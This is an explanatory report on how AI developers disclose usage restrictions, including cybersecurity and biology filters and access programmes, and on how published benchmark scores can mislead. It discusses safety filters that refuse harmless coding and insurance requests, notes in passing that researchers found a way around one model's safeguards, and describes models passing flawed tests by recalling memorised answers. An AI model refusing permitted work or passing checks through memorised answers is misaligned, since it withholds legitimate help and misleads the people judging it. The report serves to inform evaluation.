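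Location has also limited access. In September Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, so a Finnish security firm could not have used it then, however strong its credentials. When Anthropic released version 5.2 in November, it described both access programmes as "recently expanded".

### GPT-6 Astra and Daybreak

OpenAI has the same problem with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its risk policy. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws and work out how to attack many well-defended systems without human direction. One of OpenAI's protections is that Astra refuses advanced cyber tasks.

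OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. This seems sensible, since a question that is routine from a bank's security team can be alarming from someone who has just asked how to attack the bank.

OpenAI can restrict what the model does for users it has flagged, and a deployer may not be able to see whether its account is flagged. The overview doesn't explain how OpenAI flags users, whether it informs them, or how they can object. If a security company tested Astra and OpenAI later flagged its account, the model could start refusing tasks from the test set even though the model, the prompts and the published rules hadn't changed. Anthropic's fallback is easier to diagnose because the customer can see that another model answered.

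The overview also doesn't mention Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme. A defender whose request Astra has refused needs to know that the programme exists, who can join, which refusals it lifts and how long approval takes. OpenAI could have linked to the programme next to its description of the cyber protections, where a blocked defender would look.

### Notice of change

Fable's restrictions changed repeatedly in its first six months:

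| Date in 2026 | What changed for customers |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches, with a hidden limit on AI development work |
| 11 June | The revised system card replaces the hidden limit with a visible fallback |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos for everyone |
| 1 July | Fable returns, with a cybersecurity filter that stops more harmless coding requests |
| August | The biology filters stop fewer harmless questions |
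| 1 September | Fable 5.1 may search source code for vulnerabilities |
| 6 October | The security programme moves from one level of access to three |

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government forced the suspension by imposing export controls on both models after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals everywhere from using the models and took effect immediately. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans.

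The new filter introduced with Fable's return blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic had found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the technique gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. But the filter also caused more false alarms for ordinary programmers during routine coding and debugging.

No disclosure could have warned the insurer about 12 June. The insurer could only have prepared by keeping a second model ready, preferably from another developer, and testing it on the same claims. Developers can, however, give notice of changes they plan themselves. For example, Anthropic has announced that from 15 December its Defense Access tier will no longer accept long-lived API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach the model. It also named the replacement, so customers can switch before the old keys stop working.

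### What a useful restriction statement contains

A deployer needs six facts about a restriction. Anthropic has published information on each for Fable's cybersecurity limits, but it is incomplete and spread across several places.

| Fact | What Anthropic has published | What a deployer could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Four categories with examples, later a rule on source code and compiled programs | One current list for each version |
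| Trigger | Automatic classifiers with a deliberate safety margin | Examples of harmless tasks that often trigger them |
| What the user sees | A notice in the apps, a reason and category in the API | A duty on software companies to pass the notice on |
| Error rate | Results on sampled defensive work | Results for ordinary work outside security |
| Exceptions | Three tiers, with the evidence each requires | Current waiting times |
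| Notice of change | Announcements, some of them in advance | A minimum notice period for planned changes |

Developers can be open about all six without helping attackers. They can name the blocked subjects and report how often harmless requests fail without revealing how the filter works. But describing the trigger very precisely makes its boundaries easier to probe, so examples of harmless tasks are safer to publish than examples of dangerous ones that nearly got through.

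A good statement for the insurer could be as short as this: "Letters that quote medical reports can trigger our biology filter. The API will return a reason code, and you can choose a fallback model. In our test of 1,000 harmless insurance letters, the filter blocked 12. Insurers can't apply for an exemption. We will give 30 days' notice before we tighten the filter, except in an emergency." The numbers are invented, but with real ones the insurer could decide in a few minutes whether to use the model, how many handlers to keep for the blocked letters, and what to test first.

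## What must be stated with a benchmark score for it to be understood?

In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, had published two scores for Astra on launch day, 99.9% and 62.7%.

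To understand even an accurate benchmark score, a reader needs to know which version of the model was tested, and with which safeguards, prompt, tools and harness (the software around a model during a test). The reader also needs to know how much reasoning the model did, how many attempts it had, how the testers graded it, what they left out and how they averaged the results.

### The model and its safeguards

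One name can cover several models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6 in a single row, with the names Astra, Sol and Luna in brackets and one ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.95%. A company that plans to buy Luna can't tell from that row what Luna scored. OpenAI notes that "GPT-5.6 Sol" in its own tables means the version in its API and two of its products, which differs slightly from the version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

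Safeguards can greatly affect a benchmark score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, when OpenAI ran it without its production safeguards. The version available to customers at launch refused advanced cyber tasks, so a security firm that gave it the same tasks would have received mostly refusals. The 100% score is the right figure for judging how dangerous the model could be, but not how useful the launch version would have been to the firm.

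When testers leave the safeguards on, they must decide how to handle refusals. OpenAI tested Claude Fable 5.1 on a set of professional health questions and let Claude Opus 5 answer the ones Fable refused, so Fable's score of 58.1% may partly reflect Opus's answers. If a model refuses 10% of the questions and scores 60% on the rest, its overall score is 54% when refusals count as zero. If a second model answers the refused questions and scores 56% on them, the overall score is 59.6%.

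### Prompt and tools

On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message asking it to follow the project's conventions, reuse existing code and avoid unnecessary test files. The message resembles one in OpenAI's own coding product, and OpenAI says it didn't tune the wording for the test. But OpenAI didn't publish a score without the message, so a customer who uses a different prompt can't tell how much of Astra's 53.3% score on the main set depends on the message.

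Tools can change what a test measures. ARC Prize gives models no extra tools by default, and it rules out web search because that could leak its unpublished tasks. As an experiment, it also ran GPT-6 Astra in a setup called PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find its way, fight and predict the guards' patrols. The people who set the human baseline had no such help, so ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

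### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is unusually sensitive to the harness because memory helps in its games. The player has to try things, work out the controls and the goal, and use what it has learned on later levels. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move. Sol could still see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

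OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and it replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises the model's history when it grows too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features each developer built for its own models.

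The gap remained in November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Google's models have a similar gap. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 97.5% and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Whether Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 scores higher on this benchmark depends on the harness. In the Standard harness, Faisal reports 81.2% for Fable 5.2, while Mowshowitz's November post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79%. The two figures may come from different effort settings or different runs, but both put Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2, by about nine to eleven points. ARC Prize's list of results has GPT-6.2 ahead, with 100.00% to Fable 5.2's 97.72%. The list doesn't name the harness, but both scores are so far above the Standard ones that they almost certainly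 come from the adapter.

#### The case for each harness

ARC Prize argues for the Standard harness because it compares all models under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve these games using only its own notes. This is reasonable, because a model that needs special software to remember what it has learned lacks an ability that people have.

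OpenAI replies that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them that way, so a harness that discards the reasoning tests a product nobody uses. This argument is strong for anyone who wants to predict how the product will perform. The Standard harness may not have been quite neutral either. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had reached OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

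François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, sensibly ruled out harnesses that are built to beat the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can switch on, even if they differ between developers, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

The most relevant score for a deployer is the one from the harness that most resembles its own software. If our insurer built a claims assistant directly on OpenAI's current API, with retained reasoning and compaction, the adapter score would be the better guide. But an insurer that wants to be able to switch developers overnight might use software that passes only plain text between the model and its systems. That software would be closer to the Standard harness, and the insurer would perhaps give up much of the performance it read about.

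Scores from one harness should not be compared with scores from the other. OpenAI's launch table lists 99.9% for Astra next to 7.8% for Sol, but Astra had the changed settings, as OpenAI explains in a footnote. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement but 37 points smaller than the table suggests.

### Reasoning effort

Developers let customers choose how much a model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings in both harnesses and published the score and the cost of each run:

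| Effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost to the nearest $1,000 | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost to the nearest $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,000 | 98.4% | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,000 | 98.4% | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |

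The two launch-day scores differ in effort level as well as harness. The 99.9% score used high effort, and the 62.7% score used max effort. When both harnesses use high effort, the gap is 45 points instead of 37.

The effort setting also matters much more in the Standard harness, where scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%, than with the adapter, where they stay within about three points. More effort doesn't always raise the score, since Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, and with only one run at each setting, it's hard to know how much of the difference would recur if the tests were repeated.

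OpenAI states that the scores in its launch table are the maximum at any effort. Reporting the maximum raises a model's score slightly even if effort makes no difference. Suppose a model's true score is 80% and each run varies by chance, typically by 1.8 points. The best of six independent runs will then average about 82.3%. Testing a model only once doesn't raise its score in this way. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says there was time to run the model on ARC-AGI-3 at only one setting. Its 30.2% therefore comes from a single try, and we don't know what it would have scored at max effort.

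### Number of attempts

SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 55.9% and 68.7%. If a company compared Sol's four-attempt score with another model's one-attempt score, Sol would gain nearly 13 points from the extra attempts alone.

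The usual name for the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is pass@k. Testers often estimate it by letting the model try each task *n* times and counting the successes, *c*. The formula is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* are all failures, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one success.

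If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts at a task, the formula gives a pass@1 of 1 − 7/10, or 30%. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 21 of those contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Testers calculate this for each task and average the results across the benchmark.

A developer could truthfully advertise either 30% or 92% for the same model. The higher figure is relevant if the successful attempt is easy to pick out, as when a programmer runs five versions of a program and keeps the one that works. Our insurer has no such check, because a claims handler would have to read five Finnish letters to find the good one, which is more work than writing it. If the insurer cared about consistency, it might want to know the chance that two attempts both succeed, which here is 3/45, or under 7%.

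Comparing the scores for one and four attempts also shows whether a model fails the same tasks repeatedly. Sol solved 55.9% of SRE-Bench tasks with one attempt and 68.7% with four. If every task had been equally hard for Sol and each attempt independent, four attempts would have solved about 96%. Sol evidently fails some tasks repeatedly, and a customer with those tasks would gain little by retrying.

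### Grading, exclusions and averages

A score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently the model played, though many people would read it as the share of games the model won. On each level, a model loses points for using more actions than the median for people who finished that level. Without this scoring rule, ARC Prize's statement that people can solve every game would seem to contradict OpenAI's estimate, from the official logs, that the average human tester scored 48%.

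When no simple rule can grade the answers, another model often does. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to grade answers to the health questions, and adjusted the scores for answer length. Grading models make mistakes. For example, if one rejects 5% of good answers and accepts 10% of bad ones, a model that gives good answers 80% of the time scores 78%, and one that does so 60% of the time scores 61%. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 17.

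Developers sometimes also change the tasks. OpenAI notes that the Claude scores it lists for BenchCAD, a computer-aided design test, reflect three changes that Anthropic describes in its system card. Astra's 95.9% and Fable 5.1's 84.3% are therefore not directly comparable.

Testers must also decide how to score tasks that a model doesn't finish. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts them as incorrect. Suppose a model gets 400 of a benchmark's 500 tasks right, gets 80 wrong and times out on 20. It scores 80% if the testers count the timeouts as wrong, and 83.3% if they drop them. An insurer would treat a letter that the model never finishes as a failure, so counting timeouts as wrong is usually more useful.

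The leaderboard also leaves out systems that cost $10,000 or more to run, and ARC Prize's testing policy caps a single run at the same amount. Every Astra run in the table above cost more than that. ARC Prize must have made an exception or changed its rule without updating the page, and a reader can't tell which expensive models it left out.

Finally, the testers average the results. Suppose those 500 tasks were insurance questions, 400 in Swedish and 100 in Finnish, and a model answered 90% of the Swedish ones and 40% of the Finnish ones correctly. Its average score would be 80% if every question counted equally, but 65% if the two languages counted equally.

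### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that its makers could have asked. With a different selection of equally hard questions, the same model would have scored a little higher or lower. For questions that are simply right or wrong, the typical size of this error, called the standard error, is:

√(p(1−p)/n)

The standard error of a benchmark score is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of questions. For a score of 80% on 500 questions, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or about 3.5 points, so the score is best read as between 76.5% and 83.5%. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions.

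Suppose a rival scores 83% on a similar test of 500 questions. It leads by 3 points, but both scores are uncertain. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 2.5 points, which gives a margin of error of 4.8 points. The rival could be anywhere from nearly 2 points worse to almost 8 points better. If the two models were equally good, a gap of 3 points or more in either direction would still appear about one time in five.

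There is a much better way to compare them if both models answered the same 500 questions. Questions that both got right or both got wrong reveal nothing about which model is better, so only the disagreements count. Call the number that only the rival got right *b*, and the number that only the first model got right *c*. The standard error of the difference is:

√(b + c − (b−c)²/n) / n

| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
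|---|---|---|
| Both right | 390 | 335 |
| Only the rival right | 25 | 80 |
| Only the first model right | 10 | 65 |
| Both wrong | 75 | 20 |
| Rival's lead | 3 points | 3 points |
| 95% margin | ±2.3 points | ±4.7 points |

The totals are 83% and 80% in both columns, but the rival is probably better in the first, while the lead in the second may still be luck. Readers can't distinguish the two cases from the totals alone, which is a good reason for testers to publish results for each question. ARC Prize does so for its two older benchmarks, and for ARC-AGI-3 it publishes replays of the games.

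Some testers also publish margins of error. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 65.5% on its software engineering benchmark, plus or minus 6.2 points. The next four models scored between 40.8% and 45.3%, with margins of 6.3 to 6.5 points. Fable 5's lead is real, but the figures don't support a firm ranking of the other four.

Most leads in release tables are much smaller than Fable's. On the main FrontierCode set, OpenAI lists 53.3% for Astra, 53.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 53.5% for Claude Fable 5. If tasks were scored only as right or wrong and each model had its own random sample, each sample would need nearly half a million tasks to establish the 0.2-point gap between Astra and Fable 5.

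These margins are also a best case, because the formula assumes that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. If the 500 insurance questions were ten questions on each of 50 policies, a model that misread one policy might get all ten questions about it wrong and lose 2 points. If the model always got either all ten of a policy's questions right or all ten wrong, the benchmark would in effect have only 50 independent questions, and the margin would grow from 3.5 points to 11. Margins of this kind also don't cover errors caused by a poor harness or a biased grader.

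### Time and cost

OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model operates a computer. OpenAI reports scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Astra taking roughly 40 minutes per task and Sol roughly 75. In ten hours of continuous work, Astra would get through about 15 tasks and Sol about 8. Multiplying these by the scores gives the equivalent of about 10.9 tasks for Astra and 5.3 for Sol. Astra therefore does about twice as much useful work in the same time, a much larger improvement than the scores alone suggest.

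The times come from simulations of the delays, so a customer's times may differ. OpenAI used an offline subset of the tasks, and the scores include partial credit, so a model that did half of every task and finished none would score 50%. Such a model might be useless to an insurer whose forms must be complete before anyone can submit them. OpenAI also lists Claude Opus 5 at 70.2%, 2.4 points behind Astra, but gives no time for it. Opus could be faster or slower than Astra, and the difference in speed could matter more than 2.4 points to a company that runs thousands of such tasks.

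OpenAI doesn't give a cost per task. It charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra, but customers can't work out the cost of a task without knowing how many tokens it needs. For example, a task that needed 400,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens would cost $5. OpenAI also sells a fast mode at up to twice the speed for twice the price, so a reported time means little unless the reader knows which mode was used.

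The ARC-AGI-3 runs show that the price list can be a poor guide to what a run costs. In the Standard harness, Astra's run with no reasoning cost almost twice as much as its run at max effort, probably because a model that doesn't understand a game keeps making moves, and every move costs money.

### A minimum list

ARC Prize's testing policy is a good basis for a list of what to publish. ARC Prize names the model, effort and token limit in a public configuration file, declares any tools, labels the harness, explains why it has omitted an effort level, and calculates costs at retail prices. Adding the facts needed to understand the other examples brings the list to twelve items. The right-hand column shows how fully ARC Prize has published each one for Astra's 99.9%.

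| Fact to state with a score | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Who ran the test, and when | ARC Prize, for the launch in September 2026 |
| Exact model version | GPT-6 Astra |
| Safeguards on or off, and how refusals count | Not stated |
| Benchmark version and set of tasks | ARC-AGI-3, Semi-Private set |
| Prompt and tools | Public test code; no extra tools by default |
| Harness | Provider Adapter |
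| Reasoning effort | High; five other settings also reported |
| Attempts per task and number of runs | One run, no averaging across runs |
| Grader and scoring rule | Number of actions compared with the human median |
| Exclusions and unfinished tasks | Unfinished tasks count as incorrect |
| Number of tasks and margin of error | Not stated with the score |
| Time and cost | $18,817 for the run; no time per game |

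The missing safeguards probably made little difference here, since harmless puzzle games are unlikely to trigger a filter. On a test of medical or security questions, they could change the score substantially. The number of tasks is the easiest missing detail to supply. With it, a reader can estimate the margin of error for any benchmark with right-or-wrong answers, even if the developer hasn't published one.

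## How do published benchmark scores mislead?

A developer can describe a test accurately and still give readers the wrong idea of how good its model is. It may have picked tests that suit the model, copied a rival's score from a test run under different conditions, or used questions that were in the model's training data.

Some of these failures are deliberate attempts to make a model look better, while others happen because models are hard to test fairly. Readers can rarely know a developer's motives, but they can check whether the error favours the developer and whether the developer disclosed what it knew.

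### Choosing tests and scoring rules

Suppose two equally good models take 20 tests and each does better on ten. Each developer can publish a table showing only the ten tests its own model won. Both tables would be accurate, but neither would help a customer choose between the models.

Real tables are less one-sided. Anthropic's 14-row summary table for Claude Fable 5.1 includes some benchmarks on which another model scores higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 92.5% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 90.0% for Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.1 does slightly worse than its predecessor on a set of professional health questions. But GPT-5.6 Sol is the only model from another company in the table, and six rows have no score for it. Anthropic's June table also included a Gemini model.

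Some rivals' scores are missing from Anthropic's tables, partly because Anthropic takes most of the scores it lists for rivals from their own publications or from public leaderboards. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on one popular coding test in February, which is probably why Anthropic's June table has no score for GPT-5.5 on that test.

The scoring rule is also a choice, and it can decide which model comes first. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, OpenAI adjusts scores for the length of the answers:

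| Model | Average answer length | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 characters | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 characters | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 characters | 56.9 | 58.3 |

OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. Astra's answers are 240 characters under that length, so it gains about 1.4 points and moves from last to first among these three models.

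The length penalty favours OpenAI's newest model, but it is justified because graders award points for each item an answer covers, so a model can raise its score by rambling. OpenAI also publishes the unadjusted scores, the answer lengths and the size of the penalty, so readers who disagree with the adjustment can undo it.

### Choosing which version of the model to test

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download. Meta's launch text, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, gave a rating of 1417 on the public leaderboard LMArena (now Arena). That rating was for "an experimental chat version", not the model Meta had released.

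On Arena, a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then fits a rating to each model so that the differences between ratings match the results of the votes. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A lead of 17 points means that A wins about 52% of the time, and a lead of 38 points means about 55%.

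In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to please human voters. LMArena then tested the downloadable model, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The rank slightly exaggerates the gap because many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same rating.

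According to AINews, Meta said in its defence that it often tries out several variants and had "optimized for conversationality" in this one. Meta had also used the word "experimental" in its launch text. But a company that chose Maverick for its 1417 rating would have downloaded a different model from the one voters liked.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving on poor terms and had little involvement in the project, so his account alone would not be conclusive, but it is consistent with what LMArena found. Of the cases discussed here, this is the clearest example of deliberately inflated results.

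#### The best of 27

Developers could test anonymous models privately on the main leaderboard and publish a rating only for the one they released. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports 27 such models from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025.

Part of the benefit of submitting many models is luck. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the ratings of two identical models would differ by at least 17 points roughly one time in four. If a developer submitted 27 identical models with that margin, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points too high.

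A developer can also pick the version that voters prefer. When Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, they were rated 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time.

Arena disputes much of the study. In *Our response*, Arena puts the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes come in. It also notes that the ratings of the two identical models overlap once their margins of error are included. Finally, it objects to a simulation in which private testing added up to 100 points, because the researchers had chosen how much the simulated models varied. This objection is sound. The study also gives two incompatible results, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 from twenty.

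The real measurements and Arena's estimate are compatible on the role of luck, because a rating based on more votes has a smaller margin of error. But new votes don't remove the advantage of picking the version that voters like best. Arena considers this legitimate because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the developer sells the version it tested and the customer wants what Arena's voters want, but an insurer that needs accurate refusal letters may want something else.

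Singh and colleagues also found that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, which developers can use for training. When they trained a small model on data that was 70% from Arena, its win rate on an automated test modelled on the leaderboard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The training brought little improvement elsewhere. Arena replies that the automated test uses only 500 fixed requests and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with real voters.

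(Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and began the study after its own models seemed to get too few votes. They disclose this in the paper.)

#### What has changed since

Arena's rules now deal with the Maverick problem, at least for models it lists before public release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, requires the developer to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the rating until it can test the released model. A rating from private testing also stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version.

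Arena still lets developers test as many variants as it has room for and gives them the results privately. Singh and colleagues had proposed limiting the number of variants, for example to three at a time, and publishing every score. So a reader can't tell from a rating how many other variants the developer tried.

Anthropic also publishes scores for a version that most customers can't use, but it labels them. On CritPt, a physics test, its June table lists 28.6% for Claude Mythos 5 and 27.1% for GPT-5.5, with no score for the publicly available Fable 5. Anthropic explains the difference between Mythos and Fable in the same document, so a careful reader can see that the model that outscored GPT-5.5 is restricted.

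### Comparing unlike scores

Developers often copy rivals' scores because running every test on every model is expensive. The copied score may reflect a different harness, a different number of attempts or an older version of the test.

Anthropic's June card gives an unusually complete set of scores for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line. The benchmark's maintainers measured 81%, Anthropic measured 83% with the same harness, and GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% with OpenAI's own coding tool. Anthropic put the highest score in its summary table, which was fair to OpenAI. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, a lead of 0.9 points. That lead is smaller than the 2.4-point range of GPT-5.5's scores, so this row doesn't show that Fable 5 is better.

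Copying scores can also hide a difference in scoring method. The same table gives GPT-5.5 a score of 51.8 for professional health questions, next to 66.0 for Mythos 5. OpenAI's table lists 51.8 after the length adjustment and 57.2 before it. The comparison is fair only if Anthropic adjusted Mythos 5's score in the same way, and the summary table doesn't show whether it did.

Comparisons made under different test conditions don't always favour the developer that publishes them. In August 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored 60.7% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad in a single attempt. The scores for OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 were the best of 32 attempts, and for Grok 4 Google used the highest published result, from a run with a custom prompt. Deep Think still scored far higher than Grok 4 (21.4%) and o3 (16.7%). The conditions favoured its rivals,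 though by less than it appears, because Deep Think explores several approaches at once within a single attempt.

#### Scores from one card to the next

Comparing a developer's new card with its old one can be just as misleading. Anthropic's cards from June and September 2026 both report CursorBench, a coding test, and GDPval-AA, which rates models on professional tasks. Both tests changed in between:

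| Test | Fable 5 in June | Fable 5.1 in September | Fable 5 on the September version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | 1932 | 1853 | 1723 |
| CursorBench | 72.9% | 73.4% | 70.5% |

On the same version of the professional-tasks test, the new model gained 130 points, but a reader comparing the two cards would think it had lost 79. On CursorBench, the real gain is 2.9 points, but the apparent gain is only 0.5.

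OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards generally can't be compared with new ones, because its policies, graders and data change. It adds that the scores it now gives for older models may come from later versions of those models. Google DeepMind gives a similar warning in a footnote to the Deep Think results.

For a research test called DRACO, Anthropic had to replace the grading model because the original was no longer available. The test's creators had found that a different grader could shift scores by 10 to 25 points, though the order of the systems stayed the same. A reader can therefore use a table of such scores to rank the models in it, but shouldn't compare the scores with those in another document.

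Anthropic's September card also gives the old model's score on the new test. This is much more useful than a warning alone, because customers can compare the models. Anthropic also shows some of its results beside the public leaderboard's. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it measured 52.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 42.0% for Fable 5, while the leaderboard lists 51.8% and 44.5%. The differences are small and in opposite directions, so they give no sign that Anthropic's setup favours its own models.

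### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination means that test questions or answers were in the model's training data, or that the model could find them during the test. Suppose a model can solve 70% of new problems but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It gets that fifth right and 70% of the rest, so it scores 76%, but it will still solve only 70% of a customer's own problems.

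#### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming ability. It has 500 problems from public software projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. The project's real fix is on the internet, where AI developers collect training data, so the model may have already seen it.

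OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had created from an older one. It had used one of its models, GPT-5, to question three other models for up to 15 turns about each problem and see what they remembered. All three could reproduce details of at least some problems. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 recalled the exact fix for one problem. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a problem's description and fix when given only the problem's identification number.

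OpenAI also found that many of the tests were faulty. It had engineers examine 138 problems that an earlier model couldn't solve reliably, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions. A programmer who fixed the bug correctly but chose another name would fail.

The two defects interact because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the required name, so it passes where a better programmer who hasn't seen the fix might not. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. In one case, the hidden tests required an option introduced in a later version of the software, and the model's reasoning mentioned that option.

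About 82 of the 138 problems were flawed, and these make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. In June, Anthropic reported a score of 95.5% for Mythos 5, so the model failed only 22 or 23 problems. Even if all of those were flawed, it must have passed about 60 other flawed problems.

Memorisation probably explains some of the passes on tasks labelled "flawed", but not necessarily all. Such tasks can be extremely hard rather than impossible, and a strong model may guess a project's naming conventions. Anthropic had described a check for memorised answers in an earlier card. Its September card omitted SWE-bench Verified.

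The contamination looks unintentional, since it affected models from three competing companies and OpenAI disclosed it in its own model as well as the others. Continuing to feature the score after February is harder to excuse.

#### The replacement

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has harder problems and showed fewer signs of contamination. Within eight months, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken and withdraws OpenAI's recommendation.

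An automated review found 200 broken problems, and human engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, which lowers scores, while others accepted incomplete fixes, which raises them. Because the errors work in both directions, nobody can correct a published score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

OpenAI had something to gain from dropping SWE-Bench Pro, since Mythos 5 leads GPT-5.5 on it by almost 22 points in Anthropic's June table. But OpenAI's findings are persuasive, because five engineers reviewed every suspect problem and the company had to admit that its own advice had been wrong. Still, the findings don't show that Mythos 5's lead was false. Faulty tests affect every model, and they would have to affect GPT-5.5 far more than Mythos 5 to explain a gap of that size.

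Anthropic's September card still lists SWE-Bench Pro first, with a score of 81.2% for Fable 5.1. It also reports newer tests with problems written from scratch, the remedy OpenAI recommends. Even these tests can have graders that are too strict. Anthropic found that hidden tests in one of them, DeepSWE, rejected some valid solutions by Fable 5.1.

#### Looking up the answers

A model with web access may be able to look up benchmark answers it hasn't memorised. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of subjects, and people discuss them online. Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with search and other tools. To interpret the 4.1-point gain, a reader needs to know whether it came from researching the questions or from finding their answers.

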